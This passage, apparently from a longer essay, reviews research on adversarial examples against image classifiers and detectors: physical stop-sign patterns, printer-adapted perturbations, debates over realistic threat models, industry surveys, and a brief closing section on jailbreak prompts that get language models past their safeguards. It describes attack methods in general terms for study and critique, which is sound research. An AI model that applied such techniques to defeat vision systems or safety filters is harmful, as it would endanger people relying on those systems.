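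They explained why a classifier of cropped signs is a poor substitute for a detector. Cropping a sign exactly and enlarging it to a fixed size removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the attack doesn't have to work despite that variation. A detector's boxes are less exact, and the pattern may appear in a different place each time. The classifiers also received images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which a few stickers make up much of the evidence, and they could not use the sign's surroundings.

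Lu and colleagues also found it puzzling that a network's errors would persist across a range of angles and distances, and thought close cropping was the simplest explanation. The turtle suggests another explanation. An attack that averages over many views finds the rare errors common to all of them, so the network doesn't need any structure that makes its errors consistent across views.

Eykholt and colleagues answered part of the criticism by testing on random crops that contained most or all of the sign. The black and white stickers made the American classifier give the chosen answer 70% of the time and a wrong answer of any kind 90% of the time. For the German classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%. The researchers also announced an improved version of the attack that fooled YOLO without cropping.

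By December, three of the four Illinois sceptics had built such signs themselves. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and used 12 of the videos to find patterns that would each hide a sign from Faster R-CNN in every frame. Three patterns worked when inserted into videos digitally. The researchers then printed them, stuck them on a real sign and drove past. Two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which was much more extreme, was more effective, although Lu and colleagues thought that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign might have helped.

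So the sceptics had been wrong to suspect that no such sign could exist, but right that it would need a larger change. A tiny change could fool the detector on a single image, but a pattern that worked throughout a video had to be large, and a printed one had to be even larger.

### Later tests

Some researchers looked for ways to avoid marking the object. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) points out that people who inspect altered signs and turtles can see the changes, and that an attacker has to modify every object separately. It proposes putting a sticker with a pattern of dots on the camera instead. This solves both problems, but the other half of Bishop's objection then applies, because someone who can reach the camera may have simpler ways to make it useless.

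*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) revisited the 2016 experiment with a newer phone, an iPhone 13 Pro. The researchers printed six pictures, photographed them and cropped the photographs for the classifier. They limited the perturbations to between 2 and 16 steps. Perturbations from the fast method and a standard iterative attack did not survive, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. The fast method did worse here than Kurakin and his colleagues had found at 16 steps, so survival evidently depends on the equipment, the pictures or the model.

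The researchers then adapted the attack to the printer and camera. They measured the loss on the classifier's answers after the picture had been printed and photographed, but calculated the pixel changes as though printing and photographing had not changed the picture. This shortcut, called a straight-through estimator, is useful because nobody can compute a gradient through a printer. The adapted attacks often reduced the classifier's accuracy on the photographs to zero. They worked poorly when the classifier was given the digital files instead, because the search had fitted the pictures to the distortions of printing.

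The result weakens the belief that a physical attack has to be visible, although it comes from only six pictures, and a phone held up to a printed page is very different from a car approaching a sign. Printing had been the main obstacle, but an attacker who can practise with the same equipment can partly plan for it.

Reviews sometimes mix the evidence on visible perturbations with the evidence on imperceptible ones. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) introduces adversarial perturbations as imperceptible to the human eye and a huge risk for automated driving. But the signs that misled classifiers and detectors from a moving car in 2017 carried stickers, posters or extreme patterns that any driver could see, while the imperceptible changes of 2024 had only been tested on prints in front of a phone.

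## Did the security reading prevail, and was it right?

The 2017 stop-sign stickers have little in common with the 2013 photographs altered to be classified as ostriches, except that researchers designed both to make a classifier fail. By 2017, some leading researchers defined adversarial examples by that intention. This change in vocabulary is easy to document, but it doesn't show that real attackers were using adversarial examples, or that a tiny perturbation would be worth the effort to them.

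### From blind spots to attackers

The abstract of the 2013 paper describes two odd properties of neural networks and mentions no attacker. On 24 February 2017, Goodfellow, Papernot and four others published *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* on OpenAI's blog. Its first sentence defines adversarial examples as inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The post also describes the panda's perturbation as the work of an attacker, although Goodfellow and colleagues had originally used the panda to illustrate their explanation of the effect.

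This is the wide sense of the term, with no limit on the size of the change. It covers a spammer's deliberately misspelt message but not a network's accidental mistake on an ordinary photograph. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow pointed out that the standard is the correct answer rather than human perception, since people make mistakes too. He added that an input counts even if the attack fails. Otherwise, the error rate researchers report on adversarial examples would always be 100%.

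OpenAI recommended cleverhans, Goodfellow and Papernot's library, to readers who wanted to attack their own models. Security specialists test computer networks in much the same way, by breaking in before someone else does.

The subject also gained a place at security conferences. Goodfellow gave his 2018 lecture at a workshop of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's main meetings. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed the 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. They classed 88 of them, just under 6%, as adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks on learned models in general, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that Google, Microsoft and IBM had also begun efforts to secure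 their machine-learning systems, and that the market-research firm Gartner published its first report on the subject in February 2019.

None of this shows what researchers privately believed. Their definitions and choice of conference show how they presented their work, and someone who is only curious about neural networks may still mention self-driving cars in a paper's introduction. There is no 2013 figure to compare with the count of conference papers. Much of the evidence also involves one person, Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, the black-box attack, the experiment with printed pictures and the 2017 definition. In 2018 he said that the field had no generally accepted definition.

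The other readings also persisted. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, lists defending against an attacker as only one of three common reasons for such work. Another is to compare machines with people. The guide describes the gap between them as "astonishingly large" and as a sign that they make decisions in fundamentally different ways, which is the perception reading. Goodfellow named better training as a further reason. A method that applies adversarial perturbations to unlabelled data had just come first in a thorough comparison of ways to learn from partly labelled data. Even OpenAI had a second motive, because adversarial examples were a small, concrete case of software behaving in ways its designers did not intend.

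### The rules of the game

In July 2018, Gilmer, Ryan Adams and colleagues took the security claims seriously enough to ask, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which attackers the proposed defences would stop. Goodfellow was again a co-author. Adams had told MIT Technology Review in 2014 that the fooling images did not surprise him.

Their argument starts from what researchers were actually testing. Papers on defences called small perturbations a great danger to commercial systems, and well over fifty of them tested their defences in much the same game. The attacker receives a random picture x with the correct label y and may add any perturbation δ from a permitted set S, which usually contains every perturbation smaller than some limit ε. Researchers call this set a norm ball. The defender wants a classifier f with a low value of

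R_S(f) = P(f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ in S)

This is the probability that a random picture has at least one permitted perturbation that makes the classifier fail. If the attacker may change nothing, so that S contains only δ = 0, it is the ordinary error rate. Computing it exactly is usually impractical, so researchers estimate it by running a particular attack and counting its successes. A weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. By the time Gilmer and his co-authors wrote, three papers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported.

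The next premise is that few real attackers have to follow these rules. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic cases |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
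| Anything that does not look or sound suspicious | Getting a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries the desired content | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Pirating the boxing match comes closest to the standard game, because the pirate has to start from one particular video. But the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Real pirates make such changes, and some film a television screen. Spammers have even more freedom. They design pictures from scratch to get an advertisement past a filter, so there is no original to compare them with.

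An undetectable change would often be useful to an attacker, since it is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices. But Gilmer and colleagues could not find a product or service that an attacker could fool only in this way, because an attacker who fails to find an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different picture. Gilmer and colleagues admitted that their scenarios were rough sketches, and five people's failure to think of an example is not strong evidence that none exists. Still, researchers who claim that their defence improves security should be able to name at least one attacker it would stop.

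### Cheaper ways to get the same result

On the last premise, which concerns the attacker's effort, Gilmer and colleagues argued that an attacker usually has an easier option even where a subtle perturbation might work. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Their paper includes a photograph of a fallen stop sign, with the remark that this attack already happens in the wild.

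They went through other popular examples in the same way. A driver who wants to evade a traffic camera could alter the licence plate's pixels, but a person may check the photograph, so a spray that makes the plate unreadable to anyone is a better choice. Patterned glasses would fool the camera at a guarded door but not the guard, so a good disguise that fools both is more useful. A malware author can rewrite or encrypt a whole program and does not need to limit the changes to small ones. With the altered cheque that Goodfellow had described to Popular Science in 2016, a bank clerk who looks at the cash machine's image will see the true amount and reverse the payment, so ordinary forgery may be more attractive.

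The comparison with the fallen sign overlooks that human drivers may report a missing sign, while a sign that misleads only machines could stay up for weeks. The stronger point is that a car needs other ways to avoid a collision anyway, because signs fall over in the wind and some junctions lack a sign they should have. Those safeguards would also limit the harm from an altered sign.

The easiest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues called the test set attack, is to submit unmodified pictures and wait for a mistake. Every classifier with a test error above zero is vulnerable to it. As an illustration, they collected pictures that people on Twitter had used to fool *Not Hotdog*, a phone app that decides whether something is a hot dog. The pictures showed a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, and people had presumably found them without computing gradients.

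They also tested how well a defence against small perturbations works when the attacker isn't limited to them. The best defence for handwritten digits was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had yet broken it within that limit. When they changed only background pixels, leaving the strokes and a narrow margin around them untouched, the defended network got every digit wrong. A cruder attack, which drew a straight line at a random angle across the picture, fooled the network after a median of six tries and required no knowledge of it. In both cases a person can still read the digit easily.

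Many defences against small perturbations also cause more mistakes on normal pictures. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that developers should assume such a defence makes a system less secure unless they know a lot about its attackers.

Goodfellow disagreed with this part in a separate passage of the joint paper. He argued that for security, the number of errors usually matters less than how easy they are to find, whether they carry over to other models and whether an attacker can repeat them. The fast gradient sign method can alter almost any picture to cause an error, although such altered pictures practically never arise by chance. He is right that a reliable method is more useful to an attacker than an error found by luck. The test set attack does not help a pirate who wants to stream a particular boxing match, because the filter may recognise that video.

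He proposed weighing the two kinds of error by how often a system will come under attack. One defended ImageNet classifier was less accurate than an undefended one on normal pictures but more accurate on adversarial ones, so it was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of the pictures it received were adversarial. This figure assumes that attackers use the same attack as the test, and a stronger attack would change it.

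### A toy problem and its defence

A month before that paper appeared, Goodfellow had told an audience of security researchers that the small-perturbation game is "not a current, applied security problem". He called it the drosophila of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is easy to breed. He added that real attacks would not stay inside the norm ball.

By his account, the game was meant to show how a classifier behaves on pictures outside the test set, and had never been about invisible changes. Nobody has labelled those pictures, and paying people to do so is slow and expensive. But if a change to a labelled picture is small enough, the label must stay the same. Researchers can therefore use the limit ε to label a great many new pictures for free, and should set it as high as possible without changing what the pictures show.

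He had hoped that some simple improvement would solve this toy problem and also help with pictures that are harder to label, but that had not happened. The best defences came from training directly on the measure used in the game, and they failed against other kinds of change.

The lecture dismissed only adversarial examples with tiny perturbations, and Goodfellow still regarded the wider problem as one of security. This was not necessarily a retreat from the OpenAI post of 16 months earlier, which called adversarial examples "a good aspect of security to work on" but defined them as anything an attacker designs to cause a mistake. The version the lecture dismissed is, however, closer to what Szegedy and colleagues had discovered.

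Defenders of the game reply that a system which fails an easy test cannot be trusted in a harder one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put this precisely when they called resistance to small perturbations a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. The logic follows from the definition of R_S. An attacker who may make any change in a large set T may also make the small changes in S, if S is part of T, so

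R_S(f) ≤ R_T(f)

A classifier that often fails against tiny changes must fail at least as often when the attacker has more freedom.

The reply is correct, but it assumes that both attackers know the same amount. R_S is the probability that a damaging perturbation exists for a picture, whether or not anyone can find it. A spammer who cannot inspect the filter may never find an error that the filter's gradient would reveal at once. The inequality also gives no reason to expect a defence against S to help against T, and the experiment with the digits' backgrounds showed how badly such a defence can fail. The small-perturbation game is therefore more useful for exposing weak systems than for certifying that a system is safe.

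### What companies report

If adversarial examples were a serious threat in practice, the companies that run classifiers should have noticed. For a 2020 study, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and six chose theft of the model. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical adversarial examples. One security analyst was more worried about malware and deceptive e-mails, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

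Each organisation could pick only one attack, so a low rank does not mean the organisations considered adversarial examples harmless. Kumar and colleagues suggested that physical attacks received no votes because the organisations did not work with cars or drones. Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of the field, and many of the others were probably choosing among attacks they had barely heard of.

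Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described a clear attack on machine learning. Three of these were evasion, the security specialists' term for giving a trained model an input that makes it fail. In one, job applicants spammed a recruitment system. The other two were image-recognition errors by self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

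The practitioners' reasons resemble those given in the disagreements of 2014. Eleven of those who considered evasion irrelevant to their work said that an attacker could not access the data, and seven doubted that anyone would be motivated to try. Six considered it relevant but did not see it as a security matter, and one of these six thought it might be a case of overfitting, which is close to the artifact reading.

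A year later, members of the same team examined how many systems are exposed. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders could do with their systems. In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could both inspect the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. If the attacker does not need to see the model, the share rises to 34.6%. About a quarter of the participants left at least one question about access unanswered, so the true shares could be somewhat higher.

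The number of permitted queries also matters. Of the 11 black-box attacks that the team compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of practitioners reported a limit in that range. More than a third allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. The survey still gives the security reading some support, because a third of the systems would accept an altered input from a stranger, but it measured the opportunity for attacks rather than actual attacks.

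People's training may affect whether they see adversarial attacks as a threat. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern about these attacks was associated with an education in security (p = 0.017) but not clearly with one in machine learning (p = 0.10). Four of the eight participants with experience of neural networks saw possible security problems in convolutional networks, the type that includes AlexNet. The survey had only 12 participants, some of them recruited at a cybersecurity conference in 2023, so its findings are only suggestive.

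### The search for real attackers

Surveys depend on what people notice and remember. Apruzzese and colleagues, a team from universities and companies, looked for direct evidence, starting with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found no real incident there that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector had given uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks known for decades. They concluded that actual attackers "use simple tactics" and that security staff had therefore not made defences against adversarial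 examples a priority.

A contest in 2021 supports the same conclusion. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries, as researchers usually do, therefore doesn't account for the attackers' time. Only three of the 88 conference papers gave any cost in dollars.

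Facebook's spam detection shows why fooling one classifier may not be enough. It combines machine learning with other methods in several layers. The first layers block attacks that depend on sending many messages, and few messages reach the deep network at the bottom. An attacker also learns little from the system's response, because it is delayed and reflects several layers at once. By contrast, the researchers who fooled MetaMind's digit classifier received a clear answer to every query.

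This evidence is also incomplete, because an incident database contains only what someone has noticed and reported, and an imperceptible change is hard to notice. The phishing sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page that an attacker had optimised well enough for the detector to confidently classify it as harmless. On the last slides of their talk, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

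### Standards and research since 2025

Official terminology now follows the security reading. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its classification of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It lists evasion among integrity violations, which are attacks that make a system give wrong results, and has a separate entry for black-box evasion. It leaves out failures that occur without an adversary.

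Vassilev and colleagues' introduction makes the threat sound more established than the evidence allows. They cite "well-known cases" in which altered images made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes, turned stop signs into speed limit signs and got people with glasses misidentified "in high-security settings". The signs and glasses match experiments that researchers staged in 2016 and 2017. Their statement that such attacks "have been demonstrated under real-world conditions" is better supported, because it doesn't imply that anyone used the attacks outside research.

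Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025, and repeated in the version for a 2026 conference, that even the original technical problem, resisting small perturbations, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They called it a "toy" problem, in which each pixel can typically change by at most eight steps out of 255. They also argued that many tests of defences still lack rigour.

Most of the field has moved on to language models, where attackers do not have to hide their changes. In a jailbreak, someone writes a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards, and the prompt can be as long and strange as the attacker likes. People who write jailbreaks are much closer to the realistic attackers that Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to study. But Rando and colleagues argue that the move to language models has made progress harder to measure. Anyone could count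 the wrong labels on images and check that a change was within the limit, but nobody has an equally clear definition of harmful text or an obvious limit to place on the attacker. Gradients are also less useful with words than with pixels, and people often write the best attacks by hand.

There is still little sign that gradient-based attacks have spread beyond research. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that watch network traffic for intruders, repeats the point by Apruzzese's team that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to avoid detection. It adds that outsiders can rarely inspect or query such systems, and that simple blind changes are more practical for an attacker. Network traffic is in one respect harder to attack than a photograph, because its features depend on one another and attackers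 cannot adjust each one freely, as they can with pixels. The lack of known attacks on these systems is therefore only indirect evidence about images.
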